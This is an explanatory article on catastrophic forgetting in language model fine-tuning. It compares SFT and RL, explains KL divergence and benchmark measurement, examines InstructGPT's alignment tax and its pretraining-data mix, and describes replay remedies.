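# Catastrophic forgetting and capability regression during language model fine-tuning

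## What forgetting means in fine-tuning and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network loses earlier abilities as it trains on something new. In language models, this happens mostly during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular use. For example, training a model on chemistry questions can raise its chemistry scores but lower its scores on coding or following instructions. Engineers also call such a drop a capability regression. Its size depends on the training method and its settings and, to a large degree, on how it is measured.

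### From early networks to language models

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, and then the 17 that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of practice on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. McCloskey and Cohen attributed the forgetting to the same design that makes such networks useful, which is that a network stores everything it has learned in a single shared set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training on the twos changes those weights, and nothing in the process preserves the values needed to answer the ones correctly.

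One way to reduce forgetting is to keep the weights that matter to the old task close to their old values. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training on a new task. The penalty grows with the square of each weight's distance from its old value, multiplied by an estimate of how much that weight matters to the old task. Penalizing all weights equally had protected the old task but kept the network from learning the new one well. With elastic weight consolidation, one network learned a series of image-classification tasks, and another learned several Atari games, without losing the earlier ones.

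Unlike these networks, language models have had a great deal of training before fine-tuning, and their forgetting is usually partial. Early experiments by Phil Hetherington hinted that the prior training helps to explain the partial forgetting. French's workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, reports that prior training on a large body of similar items virtually eliminated interference in those experiments. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 released models with their predecessors and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Narrow failures can still be severe. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), a nutrition model assigned a carbohydrate value to the input "Hello, world!"

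The other difference is that nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning, whereas McCloskey and Cohen could test all 17 sums. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) describe the set of prior tasks in today's models as "vast or even unbounded". Any measurement of forgetting therefore covers only a sample of abilities, and one outside the sample can disappear unnoticed.

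### How a language model is trained

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text, which differs from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the numbering of the year 2009.

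The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token, which teaches it the format of a reply and the basics of following instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, then trains the model using human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A newer form of reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the reward model with a program when the answer can be checked automatically, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass tests. A correct answer typically receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

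Forgetting can occur at any stage after pretraining. Here, "base model" means the model before the stage under study, even if it has already gone through SFT or RLHF.

The difference between SFT and RL is easiest to see in the losses, the quantities that training tries to make small. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy. Let D be the set of prompts and q the source of the example answers. In the form that Shenfeld and colleagues use, the two losses are:

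$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim q}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts and answers. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so SFT raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the tokens before it.

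The SFT and RL losses differ first in where the answers come from. SFT uses answers from q, which may be a human writer or a stronger model, so its data are off-policy. In RL, the current version of π, the model being trained, produces the answers, which makes the data on-policy.

RL also has the factor A, the advantage, which compares an answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25. (GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, also divides these figures by their standard deviation.) Training lowers the probability of answers with a negative advantage. SFT has no such term, so a wrong answer becomes less likely only because the example answer takes up more of the total probability. If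 all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is why RL mostly strengthens answers that the model could already produce sometimes. Researchers who report that RL causes less forgetting than SFT disagree about which of these features is responsible.

### KL divergence and its two uses

Much of that argument turns on how far fine-tuning moves a model, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers, it is:

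$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose a base model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the tuned model splits evenly. With natural logarithms, KL(base ‖ tuned) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. In the other order it is about 0.51. Now suppose the tuned model always answers "yes". KL(base ‖ tuned) becomes infinite, because the tuned model never answers "no" and the base model sometimes did, while KL(tuned ‖ base) is only about 0.11. KL(base ‖ tuned) is very sensitive to answers the model has stopped giving, and KL(tuned ‖ base) to answers it has started giving.

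Researchers on forgetting use KL for two separate purposes, and unfortunately they use the words "forward" and "reverse" for both.

One use of KL divergence is to measure how far a tuned model is from its base model. Shenfeld and colleagues average KL(base ‖ tuned) over prompts from the new task and call this forward KL. They call KL(tuned ‖ base) reverse KL. Here, "KL from the base model" always means KL(base ‖ tuned) on new-task prompts. This measure is practical because it doesn't require data from the old tasks.

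KL divergence is also used to describe what training aims at. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compare the model with a target distribution, the one that would be optimal under the training objective. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), since its loss equals that divergence plus a constant. RL with a penalty for diverging from the base model minimises the reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target).

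However, SFT and RL with the penalty have different target distributions. In SFT, the target is the distribution of whatever source supplied the example answers, however much it differs from the model. In RL with the penalty, the target is the base model's own distribution, with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If "no" is the correct answer in the example above and β is 0.5, the target probability of "no" is about 45%, up from 10% in the base model. A weaker penalty would raise it further.

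### Gain, drop and the comparison of methods

Two numbers, both in percentage points, summarise most experiments. The new-task gain is the rise in accuracy on the task being trained. The prior-task drop, the usual measure of forgetting, is the average fall in accuracy on a set of other tasks. The invented figures below show three fine-tuning runs from one base model.

| | Base model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
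|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task: chemistry | 40 | 70 | 69 | 48 |
| Prior task: instructions | 75 | 55 | 73 | 75 |
| Prior task: general knowledge | 70 | 66 | 70 | 70 |
| Prior task: coding | 65 | 53 | 64 | 65 |
| **New-task gain** | | **30** | **29** | **8** |
| **Prior-task drop** | | **12** | **1** | **0** |

Run C has the smallest drop, but it also learned very little. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a model trained with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing, as Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) note in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. A method with a small drop may therefore just have trained the model less, so a fair comparison uses runs with about the same gain. Runs A and B have about the same gain, and B is plainly better.

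Such pairs occur even within a single method. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a tool-use task at two settings. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the other run, but 9.27 points higher on the prior tasks. Someone who looked only at the run with the higher new-task score would conclude that SFT forgets badly.

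A better practice is to train many models per method, plot new-task performance against prior-task performance, and keep only the runs that no other run beats on both measures. Those runs form the Pareto frontier, along which a model can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. Runs A, B and C in the table all lie on the frontier. A fourth run with a gain of 20 and a drop of 5 would not, because B has a larger gain and a smaller drop. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly defines the trade-off as the set of all models reachable from a base model under different fine-tuning settings, but uses loss on held-out fine-tuning data instead of accuracy.

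Comparing methods at one learning rate or at several can lead to opposite conclusions. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed, learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces this finding when each method runs only at the learning rate that is best for learning. Across a range of learning rates, however, full fine-tuning always had a checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA, provided it used the same optimizer (the rule for updating weights) as pretraining. Such a frontier is reliable only if it covers a wide enough range of settings.

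An average score can also hide forgetting. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 12% went from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues count these changes question by question, reasoning that recalling one fact does not make up for losing another. They also correct for guessing. If the model guesses evenly among the options whenever it does not know the answer, 10% of its answers before fine-tuning were lucky guesses. With a 30% error rate afterwards, about 3% of all questions would go from right to wrong by chance, which leaves 9% as forgetting.

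### The recurring benchmarks

A handful of public tests stand in for "everything else the model can do".

- **IFEval** tests instruction following. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words".
- **MMLU**, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary to professional.
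- **HellaSwag** describes an event and asks for the likeliest continuation. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, selected wrong options that fool machines but not people.
- **SQuADv2** (or SQuAD 2.0) asks questions about a paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, on which the model should abstain.
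- **DROP** is a reading test by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, whose questions require adding, counting or sorting things mentioned in the text.

All of these measures record what a model outputs, which is imperfect evidence of what it has stored. Harmon and colleagues noticed that a model specialised for coding might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which makes it hard for the scoring program to extract the answer.

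### Erased or only harder to elicit

A fall in accuracy can mean that training has erased an ability, or that the ability remains but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. Researchers on early neural networks tested for this by retraining a network on the old material and measuring how quickly it recovered, which they called savings. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned very fast, but that later work found cases where they did not.

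Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. To check whether the model still retained the old facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, so retraining could restore the habit of answering but not supply the facts being tested. Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100% when retraining started from the 150-step mark, and to 96% when it started from the end of the new training, which indicates that the model had retained most of the facts it seemed to forget but had lost access to them.

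A model can regain access to old facts without retraining on old data. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) also used invented biographies, and trained a model on new people whose answers resembled those of only one of two groups it already knew. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The paper traced the collapse to a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which made the facts inaccessible but left their positions relative to one another intact. Subtracting the shift removed the collapse. The slow decline was real loss, caused by small changes specific to each fact that built up over training.

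These experiments rely heavily on synthetic facts, where researchers control exactly what a model has seen. With a skill such as coding, it is harder to tell whether the model has lost knowledge or still has it but fails to use it. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their counts may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has. The user gets a wrong answer in either case, but the distinction determines how a developer should repair the model. Zheng and colleagues took a chat model whose safety score had fallen from 100% to 0% and restored it to about 99% with ten example refusals, whereas facts that training has erased have to be taught again.

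## InstructGPT: abilities lost to human-feedback training, and the pretraining data mixed in

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback, as the new default model for the company's API. People strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but the fine-tuning lowered scores on several public tests of reading and translation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured these losses and undid many of them by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the fine-tuning. They also published scores for SFT and RL side by side, which are early evidence on which of the two causes more forgetting.

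### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI started from pretrained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights and trained each in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came from customers and the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these answers for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out answers rose after the first epoch, a sign of overfitting, but human ratings kept improving with more epochs.

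In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A reward model with 6 billion weights learned to give every answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, for example, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%.

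The third step was RL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. The model wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. Such training can push a model towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward at each token. The penalty grows as the model's answers become more probable than they were at the start of PPO.

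Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. But the training prompts had little in common with the public tests. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing, such as a story, and only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

### The losses at 175 billion weights

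Ouyang and colleagues report scores for four kinds of model. GPT-3 is the base model, and SFT has gone through only the first training step. PPO has gone through RL as described above, and PPO-ptx through RL with pretraining text mixed in. "InstructGPT" normally refers to PPO-ptx.

The table below shows the 175B models' scores on the four tests where the paper highlights losses. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains only the question, and "few-shot" means it also contains some solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The translation test uses BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and HellaSwag uses accuracy in percent. The last column is the points PPO-ptx regained divided by the points PPO had lost.

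| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 | all |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
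| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | all |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | all |

When prompts contained no solved examples, PPO lowered the model's SQuADv2 score by about a third, its translation score by more than a third and its DROP score by over half. Its HellaSwag score fell by less than four points. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 70.4% on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage, and from 89.8% to 92.0% on a test of sentiment in film reviews.

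Larger models lost more on the two reading tests. Zero-shot scores on SQuADv2 fell by 6.6 points for the 1.3B model, 11.2 for the 6B model and 20.6 for the 175B model. On DROP, they fell by 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5 points. The larger models started with higher scores, but they also lost a larger fraction of those scores.

### The pretraining mix

PPO-ptx adds one term to what PPO maximises. With π for the model in training and π_SFT for the model at the start of PPO, the full objective is:

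$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first average is over customer prompts x and the model's own answers y, where r(x, y) is the reward model's score and the β term penalizes moving away from the starting model. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm in that penalty equals KL(π ‖ π_SFT). The KL from the base model takes the two distributions in the opposite order, so this penalty responds only weakly to answers that the model has stopped giving.

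The penalty is also small. If an answer has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start of PPO, the penalty at the default β of 0.02 is 0.02 × ln(100), or about 0.09 points of reward. By the reward model's formula, a lead of 0.09 points means a rater would choose the answer about 52% of the time, so a very slight preference is enough to outweigh the penalty.

The second average is the ordinary pretraining objective, applied to passages z from GPT-3's original training text. The coefficient γ sets this term's weight relative to the rest of the objective, and setting γ to zero gives plain PPO. For every answer the model wrote during RL, it also trained on eight pretraining examples, about two million in all. Researchers call mixing old data into new training "replay", and later experiments tested other forms of it.

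At 175B parameters, mixing in pretraining data (PPO-ptx) recovered between two thirds and all of the performance lost with PPO in every row of the table except zero-shot DROP, where it recovered 15%. Raters liked the answers of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, so PPO-ptx made a similar gain on the task OpenAI was training for, with smaller drops elsewhere.

Some of OpenAI's summary claims do not match the scores. OpenAI said in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests. But the 175B PPO-ptx model scored 15.23 on zero-shot DROP, against 27.53 for GPT-3, and was still more than four points behind on translation. Later in the announcement, OpenAI more carefully described mixing in pretraining data as a way to minimise the losses. It added that the models on the API were trained with a slightly different method, so the published scores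 may not exactly reflect the performance of the models customers used.

The paper's text differs from its results on some smaller points. Its appendix describes PPO's losses as greater in the few-shot setting, although at 175B they were greater in the zero-shot setting on all four tests in the table. The main text cites few-shot results when it lists SQuADv2 among the tests where PPO-ptx still trails GPT-3, but few-shot PPO-ptx was marginally ahead there. It also reports that mixing in pretraining data reduced the losses on all datasets. That is true of the 175B models, but the 6B model scored 12.34 on zero-shot DROP after PPO and 10.64 after PPO-ptx.

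Replay can also preserve behaviour that a developer wants to remove. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3B GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 19.3% of the time. PPO raised this to 52.4%, but PPO-ptx reached only 28.5%. At 175B the gap was much smaller, with 75.2% for PPO and 68.9% for PPO-ptx. Two outside researchers pointed out to the team that the automatic grader used for these figures overstated PPO's gains. But human raters also judged the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful than GPT-3 at the same size. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining text can make unwanted behaviour more likely if it contains examples of that behaviour, and they suggest filtering the text first.

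### Experiments with the settings

Ouyang and colleagues varied the settings of the training objective on the 1.3B model to find out which part protected the old abilities. With a pretraining coefficient γ of 20 or more, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP returned to GPT-3's level. Higher values of γ lowered the reward model score somewhat, but human ratings hardly changed. The team chose a γ of 27.8 for all three model sizes.

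The recovery is less complete than this suggests. In the full table of results, the 1.3B PPO-ptx model scored 58.33 on few-shot SQuADv2, close to GPT-3's 58.86. On the zero-shot version it scored 45.46, compared with 45.37 for plain PPO and 51.97 for GPT-3, so the mix recovered almost none of the loss. The team also used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose the coefficient, so translation and HellaSwag are more independent tests. In the zero-shot setting, the mix recovered all the loss on HellaSwag at every model size. On translation it recovered 55% at 1.3B, 53% at 6B and 69% at 175B.

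Strengthening the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy because it needs no old data, did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward on customer prompts. The team tested this by removing the pretraining term and raising β step by step to 2.0, which is 100 times the default. At that setting, an answer can become 100 times as probable only if its reward is about 9.2 points higher, which corresponds to odds of 10,000 to 1 that a rater would prefer it. The penalty in these runs pulled the model towards the original GPT-3, but using the SFT model instead gave similar results.

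The likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to customer prompts. It can keep the model close to GPT-3 when someone asks for a story and still leave it free to change when someone asks for a translation. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of material, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that this range was essential for keeping the old abilities. The penalty was still useful for its original purpose. Even with the pretraining mix, human ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2 and best when it was between 0.01 and 0.02.

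The team also ran PPO-ptx on the 1.3B model for longer, using 512,000 answers instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. The model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and gradually fell to slightly below them. Mixing in pretraining data had slowed the forgetting but not stopped it, so a developer who trains for longer would need to check the old abilities again.

Mixing in eight pretraining examples for each answer doubled the training time. When the team used only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training, which suggests that it was still forgetting. In preliminary runs, 32 examples produced better human ratings but made training several times slower. Even with the added data, training the 175B PPO-ptx model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for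 pretraining GPT-3. The method requires access to the original pretraining data, which companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually lack.

### PPO and SFT compared

At 175B, PPO lost 20.6 points on zero-shot SQuADv2, while SFT lost 6.6. On zero-shot translation, PPO lost 14.8 points and SFT lost 2.0. On few-shot DROP, PPO lost 7.5 points and SFT gained slightly. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues later reported the opposite, with RL forgetting less than SFT. Researchers have proposed that RL should forget less because it is on-policy or because it penalizes moving away from the starting model, but PPO had both features here.

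Whether SFT or PPO lowers scores more also depends on the model's size and the test. At 1.3B, SFT reduced the zero-shot SQuADv2 score from 51.97 to 36.88, while PPO reduced it to 45.37. At 175B, SFT lost more than PPO on few-shot HellaSwag. In the zero-shot setting, PPO did worse than SFT at every size on only two of the four tests in the table, translation and HellaSwag.

Even where the numbers are consistent, they do not isolate the effect of RL, because PPO did not start from the SFT models in the table. Those models had trained for 16 epochs on the contractors' answers alone. PPO started from separate SFT models that had trained for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The table has no row for them, so the losses that came before RL cannot be subtracted. The longer runs on the 1.3B model began above GPT-3 on both reading tests. If the 175B model also began at about GPT-3's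 level, nearly all of PPO's loss arose during RL.

The reward also differed from those in many later experiments, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. PPO optimised a learned estimate of what contractors would like, which can encourage habits that hurt performance on other tasks. For example, InstructGPT tends to hedge, and may reply to a simple question that there is no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility. A model that hedges would do badly on a reading test that expects a name or a date, even if it could have found the answer in the passage.

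The settings differed too. The team chose PPO's learning rates by human ratings, without considering the loss of older abilities, and tried only two for the 175B model. PPO had also learned more by the end, since raters preferred its answers to those of the SFT models. The methods might have ranked differently if they had been compared at equal gain and over a range of learning rates. The case does show that on-policy data and a KL penalty are not enough to prevent forgetting, because PPO had both and still lost a great deal that mixing in pretraining data preserved.

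### Lost abilities and changed answers

The DROP scores are unusually clear evidence that SFT changed how the model answers without removing the ability being tested. The 175B SFT model scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 when the prompt contained only the question, but slightly above it when the prompt also contained four other passages with solved questions. Four passages cannot teach a model to read and count, so the SFT model must have retained that ability and needed the examples to show it what kind of answer to give.

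The scoring method makes this plausible. The evaluation kept only the first line of the model's output and compared its words with the reference answer. For a DROP question about which age group had the second most people, the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would be right, but would score only about 46 out of 100 by the usual F1 formula, because most of its words are not in the reference. Training on full, polite answers to customers could easily encourage such replies.

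PPO's losses only partly fit this account. PPO lowered the 175B model's zero-shot score on all five of the reading, reasoning and translation tests that require a written answer. Three other tests compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed options, so wordiness cannot lower the score. PPO lost 3.8 points on one of these and gained on the other two. However, PPO remained 17.8 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 even with solved examples. Either the RL had fixed the model's way of answering too firmly for examples to change, or the model had become worse at the task itself. Ouyang and colleagues did not run the kind of brief retraining that Zheng and colleagues later used to distinguish these two possibilities.

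Three months after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, another AI developer, reported a much more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers applied RLHF to seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. They skipped SFT on human-written answers, mixed in no pretraining text and used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. They thought the KL penalty might be unnecessary. The small models' average score over seven tests fell, while that of the 13B and 52B models rose in the zero-shot setting and stayed level in the few-shot setting.

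Bai and colleagues therefore concluded that RLHF barely reduces large models' abilities, and they expected larger models to forget less. InstructGPT's reading scores show the opposite trend, with the largest model losing the most. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Many of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice with the options listed in the prompt, and Bai and colleagues found that this format helped large models and hurt small ones. Their large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Bai and colleagues also note that all their human feedback was on answers from 52B models, which may have suited the larger models better.

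The same paper warns that RL narrows the range of answers a model gives, which may make every answer a rigid test accepts unlikely. After RLHF, Anthropic's models were less than a tenth as likely to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, and the researchers had to rewrite their gender-bias test to get a meaningful result.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found a similarly uneven pattern after training Qwen3.5-4B on preferences between answers about financial filings. The training combined a form of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, with an SFT term meant to limit forgetting. Over eight training runs, the model lost 0.55 points on information extraction, 3.52 on structured data output and 30 on a routing task. The routing loss arose mainly in one phase of training, which included a temporary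 surge of answers in a broken format. Yuan ran no control without the SFT term, so the experiment does not measure how much that term helped.

### Why OpenAI called it a tax

Ouyang and colleagues called the losses an "alignment tax", a term that originally had a wider meaning. Paul Christiano, who later co-authored the InstructGPT paper, used it in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) for what is lost by insisting on AI systems that are aligned, meaning that they try to do what people want. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, he saw two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers could be brought to accept it, through persuasion or agreements among themselves, or research could reduce it.

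Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already measured such a tax without training on human preferences. They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each question and compared scores with and without them. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of the 13B and 52B models. On Lambada, a passage-completion test, they lowered scores slightly at every model size. Changing that test's formatting affected scores much more than the conversations did, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences in benchmark scores.

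The InstructGPT paper gave the term the narrower meaning now common in fine-tuning research, a fall in performance on other tasks due to alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus the model's score after safety training. This is the same quantity as the prior-task drop, but restricted to alignment training.

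Ouyang and colleagues cared about the alignment tax mainly because some developers will choose an unaligned model if alignment training makes the model worse at useful tasks. This incentive becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. They therefore presented the pretraining mix as good news, because it kept RLHF's alignment tax low.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team, counts lost performance, the cost of developing the aligned model, and the delay before its release. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, and the first round of training took about nine months. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation the aligned model needs to match the original, which translates directly into money. If the aligned model must write two answers and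 keep the better one to reach the original's score, the tax is 100%. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be too much in a competitive market, where API customers can easily switch suppliers.

By that measure, the tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of similar size, and Leike believes they would have preferred it even if GPT-3 had used far more computation per answer. But a customer who mainly wanted French translated into English had a reason to stay with GPT-3.

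## Replayed text and averaged weights as remedies

Developers who lack a model's pretraining text can't mix it into fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but they can have the model write similar text and replay that. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, nearly eliminated forgetting this way, as long as the model had room to store new information. Developers can also average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which requires no old text.

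### Two replay losses

Marek and colleagues add a replay term to the ordinary loss on the new task:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the replay term, which was tested in two versions. One is ordinary next-token prediction, which raises the probability of each token in the replay text. The other is a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's next-token probabilities on the replay text move away from those of a frozen copy of the base model.

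If the base model wrote the replay text, the two versions agree in expectation. For a text x sampled from the base model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The first average does not depend on π, the model being trained, so training can reduce the divergence only by lowering the second average, which is the next-token loss on text from the base model.

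The two versions differ in how noisy their updates are. Suppose that at some point in a text the base model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, and that fine-tuning has not yet changed this. The KL penalty is zero and does not change the model. Next-token prediction uses only the word that appears in the text. If the word is "cat", the update raises the model's score for "cat" by an amount proportional to 0.3. If it is "dog", the update lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.7. In text from the base model, "cat" appears 70% of the time, so the updates cancel on average (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7), but each one still changes the model.

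Suppose the replay text comes from a different source, where "dog" appears 60% of the time. The average change in the score for "cat" is then proportional to 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.3, so next-token prediction moves the model towards the new source's word frequencies. The KL penalty is still zero, because the text only determines the contexts in which the two models are compared.

This penalty is KL(base ‖ tuned), measured on replay text. InstructGPT's penalty, which did not restore the reading scores, used the opposite KL direction and was measured on new-task prompts.

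A simple mathematical model gives another reason to include old data in SFT. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new behaviour as the two peaks of a single distribution. If a tenth of the SFT data is old, the best fit gives the old peak exactly a tenth of the probability, and if none is old, the old peak gets zero. In a real language model, the prompt usually indicates which behaviour is appropriate, so a small share of old data can preserve much more than a small share of the old behaviour.

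### Experiments on small models

Marek and colleagues first trained a language model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one, much as it had in McCloskey and Cohen's network. In the replay runs, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. The generated problems looked exactly like the original training data, and the model lost no accuracy on the earlier tasks.

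Shin and colleagues proposed replaying generated data in 2017, before today's language models existed. Others have since applied the idea to language models using stored examples or prompts. Marek and colleagues use neither. In their small models, each replayed text begins with a tag that identifies the dataset to imitate, and the model samples the rest.

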